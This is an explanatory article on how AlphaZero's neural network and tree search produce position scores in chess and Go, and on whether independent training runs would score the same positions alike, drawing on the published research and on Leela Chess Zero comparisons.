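# How AlphaZero scores positions, and whether its scores depend on its training history

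## What is a position score, and how does AlphaZero produce one?

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). DeepMind, an AI company in London, announced it in 2017. Its programmers gave it the rules of each game but no advice on how to play well, such as human games, opening theory or a list of what the pieces are worth. It learned by playing against itself. It later beat Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, by 155 wins to 6 in a 1,000-game match, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

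A position score is a number that estimates how the game will turn out for one of the players. Nearly every chess program, including AlphaZero, computes such scores. In older programs, people wrote the formula for the score, but AlphaZero uses a neural network whose millions of internal settings came from training. This raises a question that hardly arose with written formulas. If DeepMind had trained the program again from a different random start, would the same position get the same score?

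### The value behind the score

The game-theoretic value of a chess position is the win, draw or loss that results if both sides play perfectly. Each position has only one such value because chess has no chance or hidden information, and its drawing rules prevent endless games. In principle, one can compute the value by working backwards from finished games, whose values are fixed by the rules. A position one move earlier takes the best value, for the player to move, among the positions it can lead to. Repeating this step eventually gives the value of the position of interest. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) describe this procedure, called backward induction, in *Chess AI* and explain why chess programs can't complete it.

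Backward induction works when few pieces remain. Programmers have used it to build endgame tablebases, which list the best move in every position with up to six pieces, and in some cases seven, but the game starts with 32. If each position offers about thirty legal moves and the game lasts another forty moves a side, there are 30^80, or roughly 10^118, lines of play. Pruning reduces that at best to its square root, about 10^59, which is still far too many to search. Most players believe that the starting position is a draw, but nobody has computed the result.

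A program looks some way ahead and uses an evaluation function to estimate the true value of the positions where it stops. The function takes a position and quickly returns a number, without playing the game out.

Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero faced in its first published match, had an evaluation function that a person could read. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it as a weighted sum. The program measures a list of features φ(s) of the position s, among them material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, multiplies each by a weight w that the developers tuned partly by hand, and adds up the results:

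v(s, w) = φ(s) · w

In an invented example, White is a pawn up (+1.00), has slightly more squares available to its pieces (+0.15) and has an exposed king (−0.40). The total is +0.75 pawns. Anyone who disagrees with the score can see which term to dispute. The sum is reliable only in quiet positions, so Stockfish plays out pending captures and checks before applying it. This contrast with AlphaZero applies to the Stockfish of that period. Maharaj and colleagues note that Stockfish kept a hand-coded evaluation up to version 11 and added a small neural network in version 12.

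### From the board to the raw score

AlphaZero has no list of features. A single network f, with weights θ, takes the position and returns two things at once:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here v is the score and p is a set of probabilities, one for each legal move.

The input for chess is a stack of 119 grids, each eight squares by eight. The current position and the seven before it are each described by fourteen grids, of which twelve mark where each side's six kinds of piece stand and two record repetitions. The other seven grids give the side to move, the castling rights, the number of moves played and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. The same arrangement of pieces can therefore produce different inputs if the players reached it by different routes, and the network can give those inputs different scores.

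Go requires the earlier positions because its rules forbid repetitions. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) notes that in chess the current position with its counters already captures the full state of the game, and that adding a few earlier positions improves performance only marginally. The game-theoretic value of a chess position therefore does not depend on the seven earlier boards, although AlphaZero's score may.

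The body of the network has twenty blocks, one convolutional and then nineteen residual. A convolution computes each new number at a square from the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours. AlphaZero's convolutions produce 256 numbers for every square, which makes 16,384 for the board. A residual block applies two convolutions g to its input z, adds the result to the input, and sets anything negative to zero:

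z_new = max(0, z + g(z))

Each convolution spreads information by one square, so a bishop in one corner affects the numbers at the opposite corner only after several convolutions. The nineteen residual blocks alone contain about 22 million weights (38 convolutions with 256 × 256 × 9 weights each).

Two smaller parts, called heads, finish the calculation. The policy head produces a probability for each of 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares, 4,672 in all. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The value head produces the score. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it has a convolution that reduces the 256 numbers at each square to one, a layer of 256 units, and a single output. The tanh function then maps that output to the range from −1 to 1.

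This output is the raw score, v. It is measured from the point of view of the player to move, with +1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss. Chess players count a win as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and the formula (v + 1)/2 converts the raw score to an expected score on that scale. A raw score of 0.2 is therefore an expected score of 0.6. In the training set-up that McGrath and colleagues describe, the program resigned most games once its expected score fell to 0.05, or v = −0.9.

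A single expected score cannot distinguish a sharp position from a dull one. A score of 0.6 could mean that White wins six games in ten and loses the rest, or that White wins two in ten and draws the rest. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) discusses this problem. During 2019, the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, replaced the single number with separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology* describes these three outputs, which sum to one. Subtracting the chance of a loss from the chance of a win gives a score on AlphaZero's scale. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), self-play training made such changes simple because the training games already contain what the new outputs have to predict.

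### From the raw score to the search score

AlphaZero chooses its moves by looking ahead with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search and averaging the raw scores of the positions it reaches, instead of using the raw score of the current position. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes this search for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came before AlphaZero. AlphaZero uses the same search with small changes.

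The search consists of many simulations. Each starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree of positions already examined until it reaches a new one, called a leaf. The network evaluates the leaf once to produce a raw score. For each move a in a position s, the program stores the number of visits N(s,a) and the average Q(s,a) of the raw scores found beyond that move. After each simulation, it updates these values for every move along the path to the leaf. It changes the sign of the raw score at each step back because the players alternate.

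At every position on the path, the simulation takes the move with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + C(s) × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where P(s,a) is the policy head's probability for the move and N(s) is the number of visits to all moves from s together. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well so far. The rest favours moves with a high probability and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits to a move accumulate. C(s) sets the balance, and in AlphaZero it grows slowly with N(s):

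C(s) = log((1 + N(s) + c_base)/c_base) + c_init

*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) sets c_base to 19,652. With that value, C(s) rises by only 0.04 over 800 simulations but by about 4 over a million. Implementations also differ in the initial Q they give to moves with no visits yet. The AlphaGo Zero paper uses 0, while *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* uses −1, treating these moves as losses.

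To see what the averaging does, suppose White is to move in a position with a raw score of +0.40. There are two moves, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. C is 1, both Qs start at 0, and all scores are from White's side. Before the first simulation both sums are zero, so the program takes A, the more probable move.

| Simulation | Sum for A | Sum for B | Move taken | Raw score of the leaf | Average so far |
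|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | A | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.42 | B | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.36 | B | +0.30 | +0.05 |

The second simulation goes one move deeper than the first and reaches a strong reply for Black. This lowers the average for A, so the search tries B in the next two simulations. After four simulations the search score is (0.20 − 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.30)/4 = +0.05, compared with a raw score of +0.40. White's expected points have fallen from 0.70 to 0.525, although the network's weights have not changed.

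Given the same four numbers, Stockfish would use minimax, which assumes the best move for each side and passes back a single leaf's score. If the replies in the example are Black's best, A is worth −0.40 and B is worth +0.30, so White plays B and the position scores +0.30. Silver and colleagues argue in the 2017 preprint that averaging suits a neural network better, because the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel in an average, whereas minimax passes the largest of them back to the top of the tree. However, an average also includes the scores of moves that nobody would play. More simulations reduce this effect, since they go mostly to the better moves. In match play, AlphaZero makes the move with the most visits.

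The effect of search is clearest in playing strength. In Go, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its network's most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched. That is a gap of 2,130 points, and a player with a lead of only 200 wins about three games in four.

Still, the network directs the search. Maharaj and colleagues gave Leela a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, a composed endgame in which White can force checkmate in fifteen moves. After searching 60 million positions, Leela had not found the mate and estimated White's winning chances after the correct first move at about 5%. The policy head had given that move a probability of 7.4% and a rival move 15.8%, and 92.5% of the search went to the rival. After the researchers played the correct first move for it, Leela found the mate within 5.5 million positions.

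### Self-play in outline

The network's weights start out random, so its first scores are meaningless and its first games are chaotic. The program plays both sides, running 800 simulations before each move and adding some randomness so that the games vary. Each game ends with a result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 under the rules. Training then adjusts the weights to bring v closer to the result of the game in which the position occurred, and p closer to the share of visits that the search gave each move. The program uses the adjusted network to play the next games. DeepMind's chess run took about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. It included 44 million games and 700,000 adjustments, each based on 4,096 positions.

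The network's score for a position estimates how AlphaZero's own games from that position tend to end, which may differ from the result under perfect play. The network learns to make this estimate without being given the correct score for any position.

### Three senses of "opaque"

People call a score of this kind opaque, and they can mean quite different things by it.

They often mean that nobody can tell why AlphaZero gives a position the score it does. Stockfish 8's total can be broken down into named terms, but AlphaZero computes its score using some 22 million unlabeled weights. McGrath and colleagues had this sense in mind when they searched the network's internal activity for human chess concepts, including Stockfish's own terms.

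For most positions, nobody can check whether AlphaZero's score is right, because no tablebase covers them and computing their game-theoretic value is infeasible. The same is true of Stockfish 8's scores, even though people can read the terms that go into them.

The remaining sense concerns whether a position would get the same score if the program learned the game again, which nobody knows. Silver and colleagues report in the 2018 *Science* paper that independent training runs all reached similar playing strength. But two equally strong networks can still score a particular position differently, just as two equally strong players can judge it differently.

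Some of these can hold without the others, though they are easy to confuse. A tablebase entry is correct, and anyone who recomputes it will get the same answer, but it doesn't include a reason that a player could learn from. AlphaZero's scores might be identical from run to run and still be wrong, if every run led to the same errors.

### Why Leela and KataGo stand in for AlphaZero

To test whether scores repeat, researchers need networks from more than one training run, but DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero began in 2018 as a public attempt to reproduce it, using games generated on volunteers' computers. It kept AlphaZero's policy head, value head and tree search, and *Road to Perfection* (2021) reports that by 2020 it had passed AlphaZero's published strength in chess. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, is a similar substitute for Go. Anyone can download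 either program and use it to score a position.

Leela and KataGo both differ from AlphaZero. Leela's developers added extra layers to the residual blocks early on, moved to a different kind of network (a transformer) in 2022, and by late 2024 were training most of their networks on games from earlier runs instead of on fresh self-play. KataGo's input includes features of Go that Wu designed by hand, and its network also predicts the margin of victory and who will own each point of the board. A result about either program applies to AlphaZero only to the extent that AlphaZero shares the part that produced the result. A few studies examine AlphaZero's own chess network, which their authors could access inside DeepMind. Even these may not use the network that beat Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues trained theirs for a million steps, while the original was trained for 700,000.

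## What does training make the score mean, and where can its history enter?

Each training step adjusts AlphaZero's weights to reduce a single number, called the loss. For one training position, Silver and colleagues define it as

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result for the player to move, v is the raw score, π lists each move's share of the search's visits, and p lists the policy head's probability for each move. The last term, called regularisation, is a constant c times the sum of the squared weights. It keeps the weights small, a common precaution against fitting chance patterns in the training data.

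### The score as an average result

Suppose a position has come up in ten training games, and the player to move won five, drew three and lost two. The network gives the same input the same score every time, so it can't match all ten results. A score of +1 has an average squared error of 1.1, and a score of 0 has one of 0.7. The error is lowest, at 0.61, when the score is +0.3, the average of the ten results.

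The same holds for any position s. If E[z | s] stands for the average result of the games that pass through s, and Var(z | s) for how much those results vary, then

E[(z − v)² | s] = Var(z | s) + (E[z | s] − v)²

The variance doesn't depend on v, so the network can only reduce the second part, which reaches zero at v(s) = E[z | s]. The policy term is likewise lowest when p equals the average visit shares, so the policy head learns to predict how the search will divide its visits. Leela Chess Zero trains its two heads on the same two targets (Sandmann et al., *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025), so its scores have the same basic meaning.

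An average result depends on who is playing. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes v as an estimate of the expected outcome under AlphaZero's current policy, meaning how it currently chooses moves, including random ones.

The score that minimises the loss can be far from the game-theoretic value. Suppose White has exactly one winning move, and the program finds it and wins in 60% of its training games but draws the rest. The game-theoretic value is +1, but the score that minimises the loss is +0.6. If the program later learns to find the move 90% of the time, the best score for the same position rises to +0.9. The score can also be too high. A drawn position gets a positive score if the opponent, also AlphaZero, often defends it badly.

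Few positions occur in many training games, although the explanation so far has assumed that they do. Jehiel and Samet (2000), in *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation*, point out that almost every chess position beyond the first few moves has occurred only once in recorded history. If a position occurs once in training, its average result is just the result of that game, −1, 0 or +1. The network produces a more sensible score because it uses the same weights for every position, so learning from a result in one position also changes the scores of others that it processes similarly. A raw score is therefore closer to an average over a group of positions. Training affects which positions are grouped together, and two networks could group the same positions differently.

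Training also has fewer independent results than positions. A game may last a hundred moves, but its one result is the target for every position taken from it. McGrath and colleagues took at most 30 positions per game on average, because neighbouring positions are very similar.

### Where a run's history can enter

The training set-up that McGrath and colleagues describe has at least eight places where the history of a run could affect its scores. In the table, a ply is a move by one side.

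| Part of training | Setting | Possible effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Random | They shape the first games and the first groupings of positions |
| Training buffer | The last 1 million positions | It determines which games the average covers |
| Self-play network | Replaced every 1,000 steps | The games come from a slightly older network than the one in training |
| Search | 800 simulations per move | It affects how well both sides play, and so the results |
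| Early moves | Drawn at random, weighted by visits, for 30 plies | Chance affects which openings the network sees |
| Noise | Dirichlet(0.3) noise, at 25%, in the move probabilities | It changes which moves the search examines |
| Resignation | Possible in 80% of games, at an expected score of 5% or less | The program's own score then decides the recorded result |
| Learning rate | 0.2, cut tenfold after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps | Early steps can move the weights much further than late ones |

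Two runs with identical settings differ only through chance in the initial weights, the noise, the sampled moves and the positions drawn for each training step. Hardware probably adds a little more variation. In the original run, 5,000 chips generated games in parallel, so the order in which games reached the buffer may have depended on timing as well as on the random seed.

Games don't stay in the buffer for long. At 30 positions a game, a buffer of a million positions holds about 33,000 games, whereas DeepMind's original chess run played 44 million. That run averaged 63 games per training step. At that rate, new games would replace the entire buffer in roughly 530 of the million steps. An odd batch of early games can therefore have a lasting effect only by changing the weights, which then influence the next games.

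In AlphaGo Zero, a newly trained network had to win 55% of its games against the best earlier one before it could generate training games. Silver and colleagues dropped this test for AlphaZero, which keeps one network and updates it continually. In McGrath and colleagues' set-up, the network's updated weights are used to generate new games after every thousand training steps, even if those steps made the program slightly worse.

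The learning rate is the size of each adjustment relative to the slope of the loss. Adding up the rates over all one million training steps gives a crude measure of how far the weights could move, and 82% of the total falls in the first 100,000 steps. The original AlphaZero needed about 300,000 steps to overtake Stockfish, so much of the large-scale movement may happen while the program is still fairly weak. The later, smaller steps can correct what it learned then, but they are less able to reorganise it. Smaller steps also help by averaging out the luck of individual games.

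Resignation looks like the most worrying entry in the table, because a mistaken score can generate training data that confirms it. Suppose the program scores a drawn position at −0.92, an expected score of 4%. It resigns there in four games out of five, and each goes into the buffer as a loss. It plays the fifth game to the end and draws. The average result is −0.8, so training pushes the score up past the resignation threshold of −0.9, and the resignations stop. At least in this simple case, playing out 20% of the games is enough to expose the error.

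### The argument that history should not matter

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Because they also have no chance or hidden information, two perfect players must agree on the value of a position.

Suppose one training run produced a perfect player that values a position at +1 for White, and another produced a perfect player that values the same position at 0. The first player can then win as White against any defence, and the second can at least draw as Black against any attack. If the first played White against the second from that position, White would have to both win and not win, so at least one of the two players is not perfect.

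Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write backward induction as a recursion. With results counted only at the end of the game, and f(s,a) for the position after move a, it is

V*(s) = max over a of [−V*(f(s,a))]

Once the finished games have their values, the equation leaves no freedom anywhere else.

Two runs that both play perfectly can still choose different moves. If two moves both win, one run may always play the first and the other the second. But they would get the same results from any position, and since the loss trains the value head to predict results, their networks would also give the same scores. On this argument, the policy head may carry traces of a run's history indefinitely, while the value head should lose them as play improves.

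Random moves in training complicate this slightly, because even a program capable of perfect play would sometimes spoil a drawn position with one. One training run might produce a program that prefers quiet drawn positions, where a random move does little damage, and another might produce one that prefers sharp drawn positions, where a random move often loses. Their average training results could then differ, even though neither program would make a mistake in a match.

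### What mathematicians have proved about self-play

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own, and in these games it yields the game-theoretic value. The guarantee doesn't cover all games. In poker, for example, self-play can cycle through strategies, with each new one beating the last.

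The simplest procedure with such a guarantee keeps a table with one number per position and repeatedly applies the recursion above to the whole table. Boige and colleagues note that this gives the exact values after at most h rounds if no game lasts longer than h moves. Correct values spread back by one move per round, so the table's starting numbers have no effect on the final values.

Jehiel and Samet studied a procedure closer to AlphaZero's, in that it learns from the results of whole games. For every move, each player keeps the average result of all earlier games that included it. The player usually makes the move with the highest average but, with a small probability, picks any move at random. They proved that if the game has a single perfect equilibrium, both players will, with probability 1, eventually play it apart from the random moves. This holds for any starting averages, so here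 too the starting values have no lasting effect.

Chess doesn't quite fit, since many moves lead to the same result and it has many equilibria. But by another of their theorems, a player who follows this procedure will, in the long run, average at least the result she could have guaranteed herself, minus a margin that shrinks as the amount of random play falls. If both players in a zero-sum game follow it, neither can average much more than that. The average result from the starting position must therefore be close to its game-theoretic value, even if the moves never settle.

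The random moves matter a great deal. Jehiel and Samet also considered players who never explore and who remember only the latest result of each move. If no player values any two endings of the game equally, they eventually repeat one game forever. That game depends on the numbers they started with, and every possible ending can result from some set of starting numbers. The setting is simple enough to prove that the outcome depends on history. AlphaZero is somewhere between the two procedures. It explores and averages, but it samples moves only in the first 30 plies and plays a finite number of games.

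Look-ahead search also helps such methods converge. In *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Winnicki and Srikant (2023) studied a simple method that alternates between estimating values and improving both players' moves. It can fail to converge in games with simultaneous moves, but they proved that it always converges if the players look far enough ahead. Their proof covers games with alternating turns as a special case, but it assumes discounting, which makes a later outcome count for slightly less than an earlier one.

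### Where the conditions fail

These proofs require that the procedure reach every position repeatedly, that the program be able to store a correct value for each, and that training continue until the values settle. AlphaZero's training in chess or Go violates most of these conditions.

AlphaZero's training falls short most clearly in its coverage of positions. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning With Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) analyzes learning from the outcomes of complete runs, as AlphaZero does, though for a single decision-maker with no opponent. Its result requires that every position have some chance of being the starting point, but AlphaZero's training games all begin at the start of the game. Trudeau and Bowling argue that this, together with sampling moves only early on, leaves positions deeper in the game poorly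 explored. An easily won position may hardly ever appear in the buffer because strong players avoid it. Sandmann and colleagues think the puzzle positions on which they tested Leela most likely never appeared in its training. Researchers can use solved games to check whether rare positions get less accurate scores.

The same theorem requires looking ahead a minimum number of moves in every variation. If each further move reduces the weight of a result by 10%, the minimum is 30 moves; if the reduction is 1%, it is 529. Chess has no discounting, so no depth satisfies the condition. AlphaZero's 800 simulations follow selected lines and come nowhere near searching every variation even 30 moves deep. The proof therefore doesn't cover AlphaZero, but AlphaZero could still converge, because the condition is sufficient and may be much stricter than necessary.

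The effect of limited capacity is harder to judge. A network with some 22 million weights can't store a separate score for every chess position, so it has to generalise. When Winnicki and Srikant replace the table in their proof with a formula that also has to generalise, they show convergence only to within an error bound that depends on how well the formula can represent the true values. Two training runs could then end up with different errors within that bound.

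AlphaZero's training may fail to find the best way to play even when a table stores every value separately. *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* (Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, 2021) tested this on a problem small enough for such a table. Training failed when the target was the game's result, but succeeded with a greedy backup, which carries back the value of the moves that look best. One plausible reason is that a game's result also reflects exploratory moves made later in that game, so a random blunder can lower the score of a good move that came before it. The problem was tiny and perhaps chosen to expose the weakness, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is in chess, but it does show that more capacity doesn't always lead to the best play.

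Great strength doesn't show that a run has converged, either. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that programs of this type can become champions, which beat their opponents, without becoming experts, which play perfectly. To win, a program only needs to play well in the positions that its games reach. The uniqueness argument is sound, but it applies only to perfect players, and nobody has shown that AlphaZero is one.

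### An illustration of lock-in

If perfect play is out of reach, the effect of a chance result early in a training run might last. The following example is invented, and it leaves out much of real training, including the noise at first. A position offers two replies, A and B, that both lead to a draw under perfect play. In one run, A's average result is 0.02 better than B's. Luck commonly produces a gap of that size. If half of all games are draws and the rest are split evenly between wins and losses, the averages of two sets of 2,500 games will typically differ by about 0.02.

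The search gives each position 800 visits, with an exploration constant C of 1.25. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's visit shares come close to

share(a) = λ × P(a) / (k − Q(a)), with λ = C × √N / (N + n)

where P(a) is the policy head's probability for the move, Q(a) its search score, N the number of visits and n the number of moves. The constant k takes whatever value makes the shares add up to 1. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives a helpful way to read the formula. At these shares, the sum that the search uses to choose its next move is the same for every move, so no move is due for more visits than it is getting.

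With these numbers λ is 0.044, so a gap of 0.02 is large enough to matter. The policy head starts with equal probabilities, and after each round training adjusts it until it matches the visit shares from the last search. A keeps its lead of 0.02 throughout.

| Round | Probability of A before the search | Share of visits to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 61% |
| 2 | 61% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 78% |

If this continued, A would have 98% of the visits after ten rounds, even though the gap in value never grew. The search turned the gap into a moderate preference for A, training taught the policy head that preference, and the next search strengthened it because of the same gap.

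Suppose the luck evens out after the third round, and the two replies have equal search scores. In the formula, k − Q(a) is then the same for both, so each reply's share of the visits equals the probability the policy head gave it. The search again gives A 78% of the visits, so training leaves the preference for A unchanged, even though the luck that caused it is gone.

A real difference between the moves would still change the preference. If B scored 0.02 higher than A, A's share would fall to 68% in the next round, then to 57%, then to 46%. This kind of lock-in therefore affects choices between moves that the search can't tell apart, where a perfect player could also choose either move.

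Noise weakens the effect. In Trudeau and Bowling's formula, the search replaces the policy head's probability p with (1 − ε) × p + ε × d, where d is a random share. ε is presumably the 25% that McGrath and colleagues report. With two moves, d averages one half. When the replies are equally good, A's share then drifts back from 78% to 71% and then 66%, losing a quarter of its lead over B each round. If A keeps its edge of 0.02, its share levels off near 80%. Real training also has no separate rounds, and adjusting the network for one position changes its output for others. The example shows that lock-in is possible, but it does not show how common it is.

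A preference between equally good moves doesn't have to change any score, but it can do so indirectly by changing which positions the network practises. At 78% to 22%, the network plays A about three and a half times as often as B, so it gets far more practice in the positions that follow A. As both sides learn to handle those positions, the results there can move towards the game-theoretic value while the results after B still reflect mistakes. The opposite would happen in a run that happened to settle on B. The two networks might play equally well and still score the position after B differently. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs in a chess opening where something like this may have happened.

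## Do separate training runs give the same scores?

No published study seems to compare raw scores, position by position, across training runs of AlphaZero, Leela or KataGo. Researchers have compared other things across runs, mainly the moves that the policy head favours and how well the finished programs play. These comparisons give only indirect evidence about the scores.

### Four runs in the Ruy Lopez

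McGrath and colleagues come closest. They trained AlphaZero on chess from four random seeds and looked at the policy head's probabilities in the Ruy Lopez, an opening that begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's pawn on e5. Black can bring out the other knight with 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, or chase the bishop with 3...a6, the more traditional reply. After a million training steps, the four networks gave these probabilities:

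| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 | All other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Run B | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Run C | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Run D | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

Black has 30 legal moves here, and all four networks put about 94% of the probability on the same two. But two runs settled on the Berlin and two on 3...a6, and none split the probability evenly between them. The researchers did not find this surprising, because in opening theory there is no major difference between the replies. Human players long thought the Berlin slightly worse for Black, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, championed it at the top level.

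So chance can decide which of two good moves a network favours, but how often it does is much less clear. The researchers picked the Ruy Lopez as an example of AlphaZero and human players taking different paths, so it isn't a randomly chosen position. Four runs are also too few to estimate the odds well. Two of the four ended up in the Berlin, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 93% for the chance that a run does so.

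### How big a difference in score does the split need?

The percentages come from the policy head. The value heads might still score the two replies almost equally in all four runs. The visit-share formula from the lock-in example gives a rough idea of how small the difference in score can be.

Suppose training has settled, so that the policy head's probability P for each reply equals that reply's share of the search's visits. Suppose also that the noise, on average, spreads its 25% evenly over the 30 legal moves. The search then works with 0.75 × P + 0.25/30 for each move, and the formula gives the gap in search score between a favoured move a and a neglected move b:

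Q(a) − Q(b) = λ × (0.25/30) × (1/P(b) − 1/P(a))

With 800 simulations and C = 1.25, λ is about 0.043. Run B gives 3...Nf6 a probability of 92.8% and 3...a6 a probability of 2.0%, so the gap between their scores comes to 0.017, which is less than one percentage point of expected score. In the other three runs, the gap is only 0.004 to 0.007. A strong preference for one move can therefore come from a score difference too small to matter to a human player.

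The calculation measures only the gap between two moves' scores within one network, not how high or low those scores are. The table would look the same if Run A scored both replies at about −0.05 for Black and Run B scored both at about −0.15.

There is also some reason to expect the scores to differ. Run A's probability for 3...a6 is 45 times Run B's, so the positions that follow it probably came up far more often in Run A's training games. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested AlphaZero on games small enough to compute the true value of every position, and found that the raw scores were least accurate in positions that had rarely or never come up in training. Run B may still score the positions after 3...a6 accurately, since many of them resemble positions from other openings.

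The same study includes a position where the policy head picks a winning move while the value head predicts a loss. Because the two heads can disagree this much within a single network, the four runs' scores for a reply could have differed even if all four had favoured it.

### First moves and chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues also measured how widely the policy head spread its probabilities over White's 20 possible first moves in three of the runs. They used entropy, the sum of −p × log₂ p over all moves, which is 4.32 bits when all 20 moves are equally likely and 0 when one move is certain. After a million steps, the entropies were 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 moves. These differences are small compared with the change in recorded human games, where entropy rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth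 century.

The runs had evidently narrowed their choices to a similar degree. But entropy doesn't show which moves are most probable. In the Ruy Lopez, Runs A and C have entropies of 0.63 and 0.66 bits (counting "all other moves" as one), although they give most of the probability to different replies. Similar entropies at move one are therefore weak evidence that the runs favour the same openings, and even weaker evidence that they give the same scores.

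McGrath and colleagues also compared two runs using probes. These are simple models trained to predict human chess concepts, such as king safety or the presence of a passed pawn, from the activity in each layer of the network at many checkpoints. They probed the run they call seed 3 first, then seed 1. The results matched closely, with concepts becoming predictable at about the same stage of training and in about the same layers. If the paper lists its seeds in numerical order, seeds 3 and 1 are Runs C and A, which differ on the Ruy Lopez. In that case, two networks could play an opening differently and still extract much the same information from the board.

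Networks that hold the same information could still turn it into different scores. The researchers fitted a new probe to each network, and a probe's accuracy depends on whether the network holds the information, not on how the value head uses it. Suppose one value head penalises an exposed king twice as heavily as another. Probes for king safety could work equally well on both networks, but the networks' scores would differ whenever a king was exposed.

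McGrath and colleagues don't report a direct measure of how closely the scores from separate training runs agree, though getting one would have taken little extra work. They had computed raw scores for some 130,000 positions from human games for another analysis, and could have run the same positions through the value head of a second run.

### Equal strength leaves room for different scores

Silver and colleagues (2018) found that independent training runs of AlphaZero all reached similar playing strength, but the paper's main text doesn't give the number of runs or the spread between them. They measured strength by Elo ratings from games at one second per move, so the result applies to the network combined with search.

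If several runs play equally well, none of their value heads can be very bad, because AlphaZero's play depends heavily on the value head. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that replacing the value head with a random function would make the program's moves almost random, whereas giving every move the same prior probability would only somewhat weaken its play.

But a program needs its scores mainly to compare moves. If one network scored every position 0.1 higher for White than another did, the two would still choose nearly the same moves. They could tie a long match while disagreeing about the score of every position in it. Training would tend to reduce such a uniform error, since game results would contradict it. Less regular differences could persist more easily. One network might misjudge certain endgames and another might misjudge certain attacks, and both could lose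 about the same number of points as a result.

Separate runs of this kind of training can also differ in strength. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns to predict the consequences of its moves instead of being given the rules. The supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* reports ten separate MuZero runs on each of five Atari video games. The standard deviation of the total reward across runs was 7% of the mean in Ms. Pac-Man, 31% in Breakout and 81% in Qbert. Those games have no opponent and their rewards are on different scales, so the figures don't carry over to chess. But they make it unsafe to assume that a result from one run, in one game, would hold in the next.

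### AlphaZero and Leela on the same position

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, compare AlphaZero and Leela on a single chess position with White to move. Their figures for AlphaZero come from a published analysis by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. The policy heads disagreed at the outset. AlphaZero gave its highest probability, 29.8%, to a move to d3 that got only 6.0% from Leela. Leela's favourite was a move to d5, at 23.1%, which got 10.2% from AlphaZero. Once they searched, both programs chose the move to d5, and their estimates of White's winning chances developed as follows:

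| Simulations | AlphaZero | Leela | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 65.7% | 70.1% | 4.4 |
| 256 | 74.1% | 65.0% | 9.1 |
| 1,024 | 71.6% | 67.4% | 4.2 |
| 65,536 | 67.9% | 68.3% | 0.4 |
| 4,194,304 | 73.5% | 73.1% | 0.4 |

Zhou and Riis take the near-identical final figures as a sign that Leela effectively replicates AlphaZero's abilities in chess. But a single position is weak evidence for such a broad claim. AlphaZero's own estimate moved by more than eight points between rows, so some of the closeness at the end could be luck. The two programs also differed more in their estimates for the best move, d5, than in their overall figures. After 256 simulations, AlphaZero put White's chances after d5 at 83.1% and Leela put them at 67.8%.

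Still, the result is mildly encouraging. The Leela network was larger than AlphaZero's, with 30 residual blocks and 384 numbers per square, and it came from a separate training project. Either difference could have changed the scores, but after a long search they were nearly the same. The raw scores may have differed more, but the comparison of the position's overall score starts at 64 simulations, so it doesn't show them.

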